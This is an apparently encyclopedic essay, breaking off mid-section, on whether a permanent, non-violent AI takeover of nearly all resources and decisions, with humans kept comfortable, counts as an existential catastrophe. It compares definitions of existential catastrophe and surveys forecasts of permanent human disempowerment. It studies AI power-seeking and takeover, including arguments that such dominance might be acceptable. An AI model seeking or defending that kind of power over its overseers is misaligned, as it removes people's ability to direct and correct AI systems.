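# Would Peaceful AI Dominance Be an Existential Catastrophe?

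## The scenario in which people live well and AIs own nearly everything

Peaceful AI dominance is a hypothetical future in which artificial intelligences (AIs) gain nearly all resources and decisive power without conquest and keep them permanently, while humans remain safe and prosperous. Writers on the long-term future disagree about how bad it would be. Some call it an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and, usually, any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Others see no catastrophe in a world where nobody is hungry or afraid, or think the AIs might be worthy successors. Still others object to the loss of freedom, whatever happens to the rest of the universe.

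### What the scenario assumes

Five stipulations define the scenario:

1. AIs gain their position without conquest or theft. They earn it, buy it, receive it from people who would rather delegate, or settle stars that nobody owned.
2. People are safe and comfortable, and so are the generations after them.
3. AIs own nearly all resources, on Earth first and later across the reachable universe. To own something here means to decide what it is for, whatever a land registry might say.
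4. AIs make the large decisions. People may still run their households and towns, but they no longer set the course of civilisation.
5. The arrangement is permanent. No election, purchase or revolt could realistically reverse it.

AIs might come to own nearly everything without conquest. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes such a route. As the essay *Human empowerment in an AI society* summarizes it, people gradually hand over power until the economy, the state and culture need few human participants and drift away from human interests. The peaceful AI dominance scenario involves the same loss of power but assumes that people still live well.

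A violent takeover could end with the same distribution of property, but the killing would be reason enough to condemn it, whether or not the lost galaxies also mattered. Peaceful AI dominance differs from extinction because the human population could last for billions of years.

Rule by a few humans is harder to distinguish from this scenario. If a handful of shareholders or generals commanded all AI labour, most people would be about as powerless as they would be under AI ownership, but resources would still be used for human purposes, however narrow. According to *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, neither property nor shares in AI companies will protect any human, including billionaires. If so, human oligarchy may only be a temporary stage before AI ownership.

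The most important comparison is with a human-directed future, in which humans and the descendants they endorse decide what most resources are used for. AIs might do every job there, from growing food to settling other galaxies, and a visitor might not notice the difference on an ordinary day. But if humans collectively decided that a distant galaxy should hold living worlds instead of computers, the AIs managing it would comply, whereas under AI dominance the AIs that owned it could refuse.

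### How much there is to own

Most of what the AIs would own is not on Earth. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite even if the universe is infinite, because the expansion of space is speeding up.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) explains the limit in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group, but the distances between such groups keep growing. Under the standard cosmological model, they will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Light always travels at the same speed, but as space stretches, each light year of travel covers less of a map that marks every galaxy at its present distance. If distances already doubled every 12 billion years, a beam leaving Earth today would cross about 8.7 billion light years of the map in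 its first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, half of that in the next, and so on. The total would approach 17.3 billion light years but never pass it.

Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion light-years, because space is currently expanding slightly faster than its long-run rate. The limit is the speed of light times the integral of 1/a(t) from today to the infinite future, where a(t) is the size of space relative to today. The integral is finite because a(t) eventually grows exponentially. The region within that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

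Spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation might send small self-copying probes to every galaxy within range, using energy from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion galaxies, which is the source of the "4 billion" that later writers use. At 80% of light speed the number drops to 762 million, and at 50% to 116 million.

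Two differences contribute about equally to the gap between Ord's 20 billion galaxies and this 4 billion. Ord counts every galaxy a light signal could reach, whereas coasting probes lose speed as space expands. He also uses a recent estimate of galaxy density that is more than twice the one behind the older figure. The 4 billion figure also assumes optimistic engineering, since probes at that speed need either antimatter rockets to brake or a way to stop without rockets. With the fission rockets that Armstrong and Sandberg also consider, the number of reachable galaxies is about 35 times smaller.

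The number of reachable galaxies is slowly falling. Ord estimates that about three become unreachable each year, or one part in 5 billion of the total. In about 150 billion years, nothing outside the Local Group will be reachable.

All of this assumes that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, which is less certain than it was. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) reports that a survey of millions of galaxies suggests the universe is not behaving as current theory predicts, and that some of the data hint at a remote possibility of eventual collapse. Ord wrote earlier that if expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies, although most of their matter might decay before anyone arrived, and other civilisations might claim regions of their own. More reachable galaxies would make any fixed human holding an even smaller fraction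 of the whole, while a collapse would shorten the time anyone had to use their share.

The human share then depends on how much the AIs leave to people. The figures below assume 4 billion reachable galaxies with 10^11 stars each.

| What humans keep | Share of the cosmic endowment |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | about 1 in 8 × 10^29 |
| One star, the Sun | about 1 in 4 × 10^20 |
| The whole Milky Way | about 1 in 4 billion |
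| The whole Local Group, 55 galaxies | about 1 in 70 million |

These numbers are rough. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the Milky Way has 2.5 × 10^11 stars, and if that were typical of galaxies, one star would be 1 part in 10^21. The fraction is so close to zero that this correction hardly matters.

The comfort in this scenario would be physically easy to supply even if humans kept only one star, a negligible share of the universe. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, and Ord puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts. If the Sun's output were divided among ten billion people, each would get more than 3,000 times the power that all of humanity uses now.

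### From pets to permanent disempowerment

The idea of a comfortable life under machines is older than the computer. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that machines would come to treat people as people treat horses and dogs, and that people would probably be better off domesticated than in their "present wild state". Butler expected machines to be kind because they would depend on humans to feed, repair and build them, but he still ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

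The best-known version came from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He is quoted in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a magazine article about a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky said that once computers ran a country's economy or its defences, switching them off would be like cutting off the country's food supply. People might never regain control, and would live only as long as the machines allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky also expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, which proved wrong, but his remark about pets is still discussed. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) based an argument about freedom on it, reasoning that people would still be pets even if their owners were kind.

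Minsky was talking about control of a country. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) extended the scenario to space. He predicted a "long, comfortable retirement" for the human race, paid for by taxes on fully automated companies. In space, companies no longer tied to Earth and people who had turned themselves into machines would grow into superintelligences and spread towards the stars. This is only partly a case of AI dominance, because on Earth human voters stay in control and robots never get the vote. Anyone who wants to grow without limit may leave Earth, giving up legal standing as a human being in return for enough money to set up a home in space.

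Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the internet forum LessWrong, includes no such exit in his forecast. In his essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which other users were citing by September 2025, he argues that if AI development stays on its current path and soon produces AIs capable of open-ended technological progress on their own, humanity will probably survive, live well on meagre resources, and never get more than a tiny share of the cosmic endowment.

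Nesov argues that a mature superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond any human mind, would have no shortage of know-how. Looking after humanity would therefore take only matter and computing power, and good human lives need very little of either. Such an AI would also have no use for people. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of the value that farmers extract from them, and an AI that wants nothing from humans would have no comparable motive to make them suffer. Nesov expects tolerable treatment because AIs will not need people, which reverses Butler's argument that machines would be kind because they needed people.

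Even a faint regard for human welfare would then be enough to keep people alive and well. Nesov finds it plausible that AIs will have this regard, because developers train them on human writing and make at least partly successful attempts to give them human values. He compares the situation to one in which people could save an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. They probably wouldn't want to let it die out if saving it took few resources and was completely safe.

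But AIs that care only slightly about humans would not give them galaxies. Matter stays scarce no matter how good technology gets, so the AIs could not use any star they gave to humans for their own ends. They would give humanity a large part of the endowment only if they cared about it roughly as much as they care about their own projects, and Nesov doubts that they will. In a reply to a reader, he put the chance of humans capturing a significant share at perhaps 2%, of extinction at 20%, and of a future that badly warps what people would have wanted at perhaps 1%. That leaves roughly three quarters for permanent disempowerment.

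Those odds are Nesov's own judgement, with no model behind them, and they do not transfer directly to peaceful AI dominance because his category is wider. It includes worlds in which AIs took power by force, and he allows that a stingy superintelligence might let the people now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Either would break the scenario's stipulations. One commenter also objected that the middle outcome is fragile, because AIs that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share real power. Nesov replies that keeping people alive would take almost no resources, which widens the range of attitudes under which they survive, though he concedes that this helps only up to a point. It is also uncertain whether AIs would go on leaving humans their share, but the scenario assumes that they would.

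### Two ways of comparing futures

Suppose that ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives around one star for as long as it shines. In the alternative, humans direct the future, and equally happy people live throughout 4 billion galaxies. Almost all the people who would live in the second future never exist in the first.

On the impersonal view, an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody who exists in it, for example because fewer people get to live good lives. Someone who holds this view can regard the one-star future as an almost total loss, however pleasant it is for its inhabitants. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, usually someone who exists now or will exist anyway. The people who could have lived in other galaxies are then not victims, because they never exist.

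Neither view alone determines whether this scenario is a catastrophe. Someone who holds the impersonal view might think that the AIs' own lives are good and make up for the human lives that never happen. On a person-affecting view, some living people could still lose out. Nesov points out that a given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so a person with a small allotment could not fulfill a hope of growing over the ages into a mind equal to the strongest AIs, and even someone who lived a very long time would eventually run out of resources.

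The distinction also affects arguments about how fast to build AI. Nesov thinks the remaining arguments for speed mostly rest on putting the health and lifespan of people alive today ahead of the whole future of humanity, and he has little patience for that priority. On a person-affecting view, the same priority can look like simple concern for the people who exist.

In this scenario, every human goes on living safely and well, but humanity permanently loses nearly everything it could have reached, along with its say over what happens there. The question is whether that loss is an existential catastrophe.

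## Definitions of existential catastrophe applied to the scenario

Whether peaceful AI dominance is an existential catastrophe depends partly on what the term means. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) compares definitions based on extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential. An asteroid that killed everyone would qualify under all of them, but a world in which everyone survives in comfort would qualify under only some.

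### Extinction

The narrowest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Peaceful AI dominance does not meet this definition, because people survive. Greaves finds two faults in it. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only an early extinction could be a catastrophe. Second, if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species whose members lived just as well, the original species would be gone without anything having gone wrong. Her improved definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

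The scenario does not meet that condition either. Humans still exist, and if the AIs are sentient, they are also intelligent, sentient life from Earth.

Defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone leaves out some outcomes that seem about as bad. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, prevents rebellion with mass surveillance, and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and nobody survives. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the worst of the damage came earlier, when the regime became permanent, because some disaster was then bound to wipe out humanity.

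Under peaceful AI dominance, humans confined to one star would similarly lose the rest of the universe when the AIs' ownership became permanent, perhaps billions of years before the last person died. But a totalitarian regime presumably makes its subjects miserable, while the people in this scenario live well. The totalitarian example is good evidence that an existential catastrophe can happen even if humans survive, but it does not settle whether one can happen when the survivors live comfortably.

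### Bostrom's definitions

The concept of existential risk comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk is global in scope and "terminal" in intensity, meaning it either kills its victims or permanently takes away most of their chance to live the sort of life they aspire to. For a single person, a life sentence or severe brain damage would be terminal in this sense.

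By that standard, whether peaceful AI dominance is an existential catastrophe depends on what people want. Someone who wants a family, a garden and interesting work loses nothing, but someone who hopes to have a say in what civilisation does with the galaxies loses nearly everything. According to *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015), Bostrom later reworded the test so that an outcome is terminal if it causes death or permanently and drastically reduces quality of life. Peaceful AI dominance would not be terminal under that wording, because quality of life stays high.

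The 2002 paper also divides existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction, which does not happen here. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", meaning beings with far greater abilities than present humans. The scenario looks like a crunch if we consider only the humans, who stay roughly as they are while the machines become far more capable. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises, but it is only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligence that takes over and pursues the faulty goals its makers gave it. A whimper is a gradual, irreversible change that leaves little or nothing of what people value. That might be the best label if AIs acquired everything slowly, by outcompeting people.

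Bostrom replaced this scheme in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Its definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The new classes depend on technological maturity, which is roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive capacity and control over nature as physics allows:

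- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches it.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches it, but in a way that irreparably limits the future to a small part of its possible value.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches it with good prospects, and some later development permanently ruins them.

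Peaceful AI dominance is probably a flawed realisation. Humans do not go extinct, and technology keeps advancing to maturity, so civilisation as a whole does not stagnate, but it may not use its technology well. The scenario would instead be subsequent ruination if humans first ran a mature civilisation for a few centuries and then gave up control of it.

All of this assumes that the AIs do little of value with what they own. Bostrom acknowledged in 2002 that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. The same problem applies to flawed realisations.

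Torres goes further and argues that no facts could settle what "potential" means. A transhumanist, who wants people to exceed their biological limits through technology, might measure it by growth and information processing. An anarcho-primitivist might think humanity would fulfil its potential by returning to hunting and gathering. Torres also describes a case in which the definition seems to fail. Somebody uploads a religious extremist's mind to a computer, and the mind copies itself into a whole society, becomes superintelligent, exterminates humanity, settles the cosmos and lives happily ever after. Although every human is dead, this is not an existential catastrophe under a literal reading of Bostrom's definition, because Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and fulfilled its potential.

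If a massacre can fail to count as an existential catastrophe because flourishing successors follow it, a peaceful handover to such successors can certainly fail to count too. Torres proposes to fix this by specifying whose fate matters, either the present population or any future population that we care about. The massacre would then count, but there would be less reason to count peaceful AI dominance, because the present population is fine and the other people one might care about never exist.

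### What "potential" could mean

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Some potential may survive, but "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". In the 2020 Convergence Analysis essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Michael Aird quotes this passage and suggests including "the vast majority" of potential in the definition itself. He classes smaller permanent losses as "non-existential trajectory changes", and adds that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

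If potential means the resources humans could use, the scenario is easily an existential catastrophe, because humans might keep only one star. But Ord says "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create, which might include the AIs.

Ord thinks a catastrophe can be painless at the time. He compares a civilisation that locks in its present condition to a child whose parents decide not to educate it. The child is not suffering, but the decision may already have fixed a terrible outcome. The comparison fits peaceful AI dominance fairly well, except that an uneducated child grows into a worse-off adult, while in the scenario no later human needs to be worse off than people are today. It therefore supports the claim that a catastrophe can be painless, but not the harder claim that one can have no victims.

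Ord deliberately left open how to measure potential, but he mentions the value of the best future still open to humanity as one option. Joe Carlsmith points out a difficulty with this in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). A totalitarian regime or a group of AIs could choose a wonderful future if they wanted to, so that future is "open" in the same sense that jumping out of a window is open to Carlsmith. On this reading, peaceful AI dominance might not reduce humanity's potential at all, because the AIs could always decide to give the galaxies back.

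Greaves rejects the reading for similar reasons. Strictly speaking, hardly anything ever becomes impossible, since even after extinction an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could restore humanity exactly as it was. She also imagines a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best future is still possible, yet it would be odd to say that no existential catastrophe had happened.

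Ord also considers defining humanity's potential as the value it could expect if it followed the best possible policy. Greaves objects that many catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because people will not follow the best policy. With AIs in charge, the result of applying this definition depends largely on whether "humanity" includes them. Humans who own almost nothing could not achieve much on their own, even with perfect choices. If the AIs are included, the best policy has them devoting every galaxy to its best use, so the definition counts no loss of potential even if they will never do this. Greaves concludes that the sensible way to understand potential is as expected value.

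### Loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, meaning the average value of all the ways the future might go, weighted by probability. This definition works even for a regime with a slim chance of being overthrown, because most of the expected value is lost when the regime takes power. If the last chance of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe.

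Greaves turns this into a formula:

EV − EV(C) > α × [EV − EV(X)]

EV is the expected value of the future before the event. EV(C) is what it would be if the event C happened, and EV(X) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The threshold α is a fraction such as 90%, although Greaves thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Under this definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than a fraction α of the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy.

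Using extinction as the benchmark avoids the need to define a future of zero value, because only differences in value matter. The benchmark also excludes anything good that would happen regardless of humanity, such as the pleasures of unknown aliens.

Suppose extinction scores 0, the best possible future scores 100, and the expected value of the future is now 50. Peaceful AI dominance then occurs, and the whole future, including the comfortable humans and whatever the AIs do, is worth some percentage of the best one.

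| Value under AI dominance | Points lost | Share of expected value lost | More than 50%? | More than 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 40% | No | No |
| 10 | 40 | 80% | Yes | No |
| 0 | 50 | 100% | Yes | Yes |

With these numbers, the scenario is an existential catastrophe on the lower threshold if the future scores below 25, and on the higher threshold if it scores below 5. If value grows in proportion to resources, nearly all of the score comes from what the AIs do, because humans have such a small share of the resources.

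The starting figure matters as much as the score. If the future was worth 80 in expectation before the AIs took over, a score of 30 is a loss of 62.5%, which meets the lower threshold. If it was worth 35, the same score is a loss of only about 14%. Two people could agree on how good peaceful AI dominance would be and still disagree about whether to call it an existential catastrophe.

### Why not compare with the best future?

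An ordinary future worth 50 would count as a loss of 50%, without anything in particular having gone wrong, if we compared it with the best future humanity could have had. The scenario, with a score of 30, would be a loss of 70% by that comparison, which might otherwise seem more natural.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord criticize Bostrom's 2013 definition because, if loss is measured against the most optimistic potential, every failure to achieve a "eucatastrophe" is itself a catastrophe. They use that word for an event that makes the expected value of the future much greater, such as the origin of life. A barren planet where life might have started but never did would then be the site of an existential catastrophe lasting billions of years. They think it's clearer to say that something very good failed to happen there.

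Greaves also notes that if humanity never settles other planets, that is literally a non-event, so one might not want to call it a catastrophe. An event that made settlement far less likely could still be one. Under peaceful AI dominance, that event would be the AIs acquiring the resources that humans would otherwise have used.

Comparing with the expected future is also awkward, because a bad outcome stops being a catastrophe once everybody expects it. Nesov gives 2% odds to humans getting a significant share of the universe, 77% to permanent disempowerment, 20% to extinction, and 1% to a badly warped future. If these outcomes score 100, 10, 0, and 0, the expected value of the future is 9.7, so permanent disempowerment would be a slight improvement. If disempowerment scores 1 instead, the expected value is 2.77, and disempowerment would lose 64% of it, which meets only the lower threshold.

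Greaves notes that, in general, an outcome that is already close to certain does not count as a catastrophe when it arrives, because its arrival changes little. Her definition is relative to a time and to a person's evidence, so a pessimist could measure the loss from an earlier date, when the prospects were better. It is still strange that expecting a disaster makes it harder to classify as one.

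Carlsmith raises another problem with expectations, which is that if a person's own beliefs set the probabilities, bad news can count as an existential catastrophe. An example is the discovery that the universe is much smaller than anyone thought. Greaves handles such cases by separating what an event causes from what it reveals. In one of her examples, a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, and the public, which still hopes to overthrow it, later finds out. The discovery greatly lowers the public's expectations without making the future itself any worse.

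She therefore works out an event's consequences using counterfactual imaging, which changes the probability only of what the event would cause. By this method, the dictatorship's takeover is the catastrophe and the discovery is only evidence of it. The same would be true if people under AI dominance believed for two centuries that they could buy back the galaxies and then learned that they never could.

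### Slow changes that nobody notices

If people gradually give up power by selling and delegating, peaceful AI dominance might come about without a dramatic moment. It's reasonable to ask whether such a gradual change is an event at all.

Aird thinks a slow process can be an existential catastrophe even if it never looks catastrophic to anyone. He draws on Ord's discussion of climate change, in which the catastrophe occurs at the point of no return, possibly long before the worst effects. Ord also describes "desired dystopias" that their inhabitants would welcome. In one, people deliberately replace themselves with something they do not realise is much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists permanent human disempowerment as an endpoint separate from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and notes that it need not start with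 an acute disaster.

A slow process causes a technical problem for a threshold. Suppose the transfer takes sixty years, and each year's sales and delegations remove 4% of the remaining expected value. No single year's loss is close to 50%, but after sixty years a future once worth 50 is worth about 4.3, a total loss of 91%. The transition is an existential catastrophe, even on the 90% threshold, if it counts as one event, but not if each year counts as a separate event.

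Greaves discusses a version of the definition that doesn't require identifying the year in which the catastrophe happened. On this version, an existential catastrophe has occurred between two dates if expected value, calculated from the objective chances at each date, has fallen by a large enough fraction. She mildly prefers her other version, based on evidence and imaging, because it is unclear whether the objective chances should come from physics, biology, economics or some other level of description. For a gradual handover, comparing two dates seems more useful.

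The definition should not count every small contribution to a catastrophe as a catastrophe itself. Greaves gives the example of a person who helps somebody cross the road and, by unpredictably affecting who is later born, causes a totalitarian takeover a century later. This act would be an existential catastrophe if the term covered any event that in fact leads to an enormous loss, but not under a definition based on expected value, because as far as anyone could tell, the act did not make a takeover more likely. Selling one company to an AI would usually not count either, for the same reason.

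Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. Otherwise a brief period of suffering on an astronomical scale could count, even if everything then returned to normal. Torres thinks "permanent" is too strong, since it excludes a civilisation that is crippled for billions of years and then recovers. The requirement doesn't affect whether peaceful AI dominance counts, so long as the scenario's assumptions hold.

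### Giant pandas and disempowered humans

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi say that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. In one of their examples, which is very close to this scenario, a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with what people want) disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as humans conserve giant pandas.

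The panda comparison captures the difference between protecting a species and letting it decide anything, but pandas never had the prospect of a future in space to lose. MacAskill and Assadi also build the crucial judgement into the example by stating that the future has near-zero value. If that is true, keeping some humans alive does not change it. In peaceful AI dominance, the value of what the AIs do is an open question, and we can't settle it using the panda comparison.

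MacAskill and Assadi are sceptical of relying heavily on the category of existential catastrophe. They argue that futures vary continuously in value, and they reject the idea that nearly all of them will be either excellent or worthless. In the worked example, a score of 26 is a loss of 48% and a score of 24 is a loss of 52%, so the lower threshold separates two futures that hardly differ. This is a serious problem for any rule under which people should care only about avoiding existential catastrophes.

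Carlsmith treats disempowerment more cautiously. In a report first released in 2021, he argues step by step that AIs may seek power over people and end up disempowering all of humanity. His final premise is that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. He loosely follows Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take.

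Later summaries of the argument, including *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), also list this claim as a separate premise. Listing it separately is useful because someone could accept every earlier step, conclude that AIs will probably end up in charge, and still deny that this would be a catastrophe.

Carlsmith describes how one might argue that an AI takeover would not be an existential catastrophe. Perhaps all sufficiently intelligent minds come to want similar things, because those things are objectively right or because cooperation benefits them. Or perhaps the AIs that took over would be conscious and happy, would get what they want, or would share some human values. He doubts that objective rightness would make minds converge and finds the other possibilities harder to assess, but does not examine them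 in depth.

He stresses the word "unintentional". Sharing power with AIs might eventually be the right thing to do, he thinks, provided that people choose it deliberately and with full knowledge of what they are doing. He worries that people will lose control before they are mature enough to understand the options, and says he is not arguing that humans have some deep right to power over the AIs they build.

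Peaceful AI dominance falls only partly within Carlsmith's category of unintentional disempowerment. He allows that AIs could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services, so a scenario without conquest can still qualify. But it doesn't qualify if people hand over power willingly, understanding that the handover is permanent and how the AIs will use the universe. It does if each person merely hires a cheaper manager and nobody ever chooses the overall result. Most realistic versions are probably closer to this second case, since people can agree to every contract without agreeing to their combined result.

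### Is "existential" the wrong word?

Many people would find it bizarre to call a world where nobody dies an existential catastrophe. Arepo (2022) makes this complaint at length in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*. On the usual definitions, an existential catastrophe need not concern anyone's existence or be recognisable as a catastrophe to anyone alive. A civilisation that lived happily on Earth until the Sun died would qualify simply because it never spread through the universe.

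Arepo adds that it would also be an existential catastrophe if everyone adopted an ethical theory that didn't aim to maximise the total amount of good life. He favours theories that do aim for this, but thinks the terminology should not presuppose them. He would rather treat how good future life will be and how much of it there will be as separate questions.

*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, makes a broader version of this objection. They criticise the field for defining existential risk as the loss of a future that reflects utilitarian and transhumanist values, which they say most people do not share. In their view, the study of extinction risks should not depend on a theory of what humanity ought to become.

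Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word "existential". If it misleads, she says, the broader concept needs a better name, but it still needs a definition. She also suggests replying that the catastrophe does concern existence, because a flourishing future might or might not exist. This reply defends the label but doesn't make it less confusing. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who defend the broad concept, recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever one means extinction, because everybody understands that term.

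The objection is strong as advice about communication, since most readers of a headline calling peaceful AI dominance an "existential catastrophe" would expect deaths. It is a weaker argument about the scenario itself, because the size of the loss does not depend on what it is called. Anyone who thinks the galaxies matter can drop the word "existential" and still say that humanity would lose most of the value its future could have had.

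### The argument from lost potential

The case for calling the scenario an existential catastrophe involves no cruelty or violence. It has five premises:

1. Losing most of the value that the future could attain is an existential catastrophe, if the loss is permanent.
2. Most of that value depends on how the cosmic endowment is used.
3. AIs that owned the endowment would realise little of that value.
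4. Value is counted impersonally, so that good lives which never happen are a loss even if nobody is worse off.
5. The loss is permanent.

It follows that peaceful AI dominance is an existential catastrophe.

The first premise is mostly a matter of definition, but "could attain" is ambiguous between the best possible value and the expected value. In the worked example, a future worth 30 out of 100 has lost 70% of the best possible value but only 40% of the expected value. A reader who accepts Cotton-Barratt and Ord's reasons for using expected value should take the premise to mean most of the value the future could reasonably be expected to contain. On that reading, the other premises have to establish a larger loss.

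The size of the loss depends on premises 2 and 3 together. Suppose that 95 of the 100 points of value depend on the cosmic endowment and that comfortable humans at home secure the other 5. If the expected value beforehand was 50, the AIs would need to realise about 21% of the 95 points to limit the loss to half. If instead only 60 points depend on the endowment, perhaps because value approaches a ceiling, humans at home would secure 40. Even if the AIs realised none of the 60, value would fall only from 50 to 40, a loss of 20%.

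Premise 4 also affects the benchmark. Greaves assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, but accepts that some person-affecting views may not support this. People who hold such a view would need a different benchmark.

Bostrom noted in 2002 that if a desirable future is mainly one that includes as many as possible of the people alive now, then even a smooth transition to a wonderful posthuman world that took eighty years would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of those people would be dead. By that standard, a future in which AIs quickly cured ageing and then kept the galaxies for themselves could be preferable to a human-directed future that arrived too late for anyone now living.

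Premise 5 is easy to misread, because the AIs could own the galaxies forever and still change their minds about how to use them, so the loss might not be permanent. A 1% chance of this would make little difference, as with the dictatorship that might fall. But if there were a 30% chance that the AIs would eventually put the whole endowment to its best use, the future would be worth at least 30 points in expectation. The loss would be at most 40%, which is too small to meet either threshold.

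## Whether AIs could count as heirs to humanity's potential

The argument from lost potential assumes that AIs would do little of value with the galaxies they owned. This assumption matters because humans would hold almost none of the cosmic endowment under peaceful AI dominance. If the AIs filled it with wonderful lives, the future might still have nearly all of its value, even though humanity would have lost its inheritance.

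To judge the assumption, we need to know whether humanity's potential includes what AIs achieve, and then whether they would achieve anything good.

### Whose potential the definitions protect

In 2013, Bostrom deliberately defined existential risk in terms of threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", because he saw no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what people have reason to value. Intelligent machines from Earth fit his wording even if they feel nothing.

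Ord puts humans at the centre of his definition because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. If humanity fails, he writes, the capacity to push towards what is best or just will vanish from the world. So the successors he includes in humanity must also be moral agents. An AI that could recognise that it was misusing a galaxy, and stop, would presumably qualify, but one that managed the galaxy brilliantly while ignoring every moral argument would not.

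For Greaves, humans are special among Earth's species because they have an unusually high capacity for well-being and are intelligent enough to have a realistic chance of settling space. If AIs replaced humans as the dominant species, she says, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the AIs were also sentient and intelligent. In a footnote crediting the philosopher Adam Bales, she adds that it matters more fundamentally that large numbers of beings with good lives exist throughout the long future. AIs with no feelings could therefore replace humanity without an existential catastrophe if they went on to create such beings. Greaves claims only that this is possible and doesn't estimate how likely real AIs are to do it.

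Nesov sets the strictest condition in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He takes "the future of humanity" to mean all the minds and developments that grow out of present human civilisation, and accepts that it may eventually contain no biological humans and many minds that were never human. But he excludes sufficiently alien AIs unless humanity's future, on reflection, would endorse them as a good part of itself.

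These conditions come apart when AIs are happy and numerous but humans would reject them after careful thought.

| | What AIs need | Happy AIs that humans would reject on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Intelligence and an origin on Earth | Count |
| Ord | Responsiveness to moral reasons | Count if they are moral agents |
| Greaves | Intelligence and sentience, or a record of creating good lives | Need not be a catastrophe |
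| Nesov | Endorsement on reflection | Do not count |

Peaceful acquisition does not satisfy Nesov's condition, because a person who hires an AI accountant endorses the price and the service, not a plan for how to use the galaxies. Some people might endorse an AI more fully. A commenter in the online discussion *Alignment and succession* imagines someone who finds a future AI so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that they want it to continue as their descendant in place of biological children. The commenter thinks ordinary human intuitions could lead a person to want this, without a grand theory of value. But that person would be endorsing one AI they knew well, and other AIs might own the galaxies.

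Defining humanity broadly enough to include AIs also leaves open the harder question of whether they would fulfil its potential. Their achievements would count towards fulfilling it, but a civilisation of AI heirs that wasted the universe's resources would still be a flawed realisation in Bostrom's sense.

### AIs as children and descendants

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, accepts much of the forecast behind peaceful AI dominance but denies that it would be a disaster. He expects artificial minds, along with people who upgrade their own minds, to end up with most wealth and political influence. Other humans would retire comfortably on their property and welfare payments, or could upload themselves and join the AIs.

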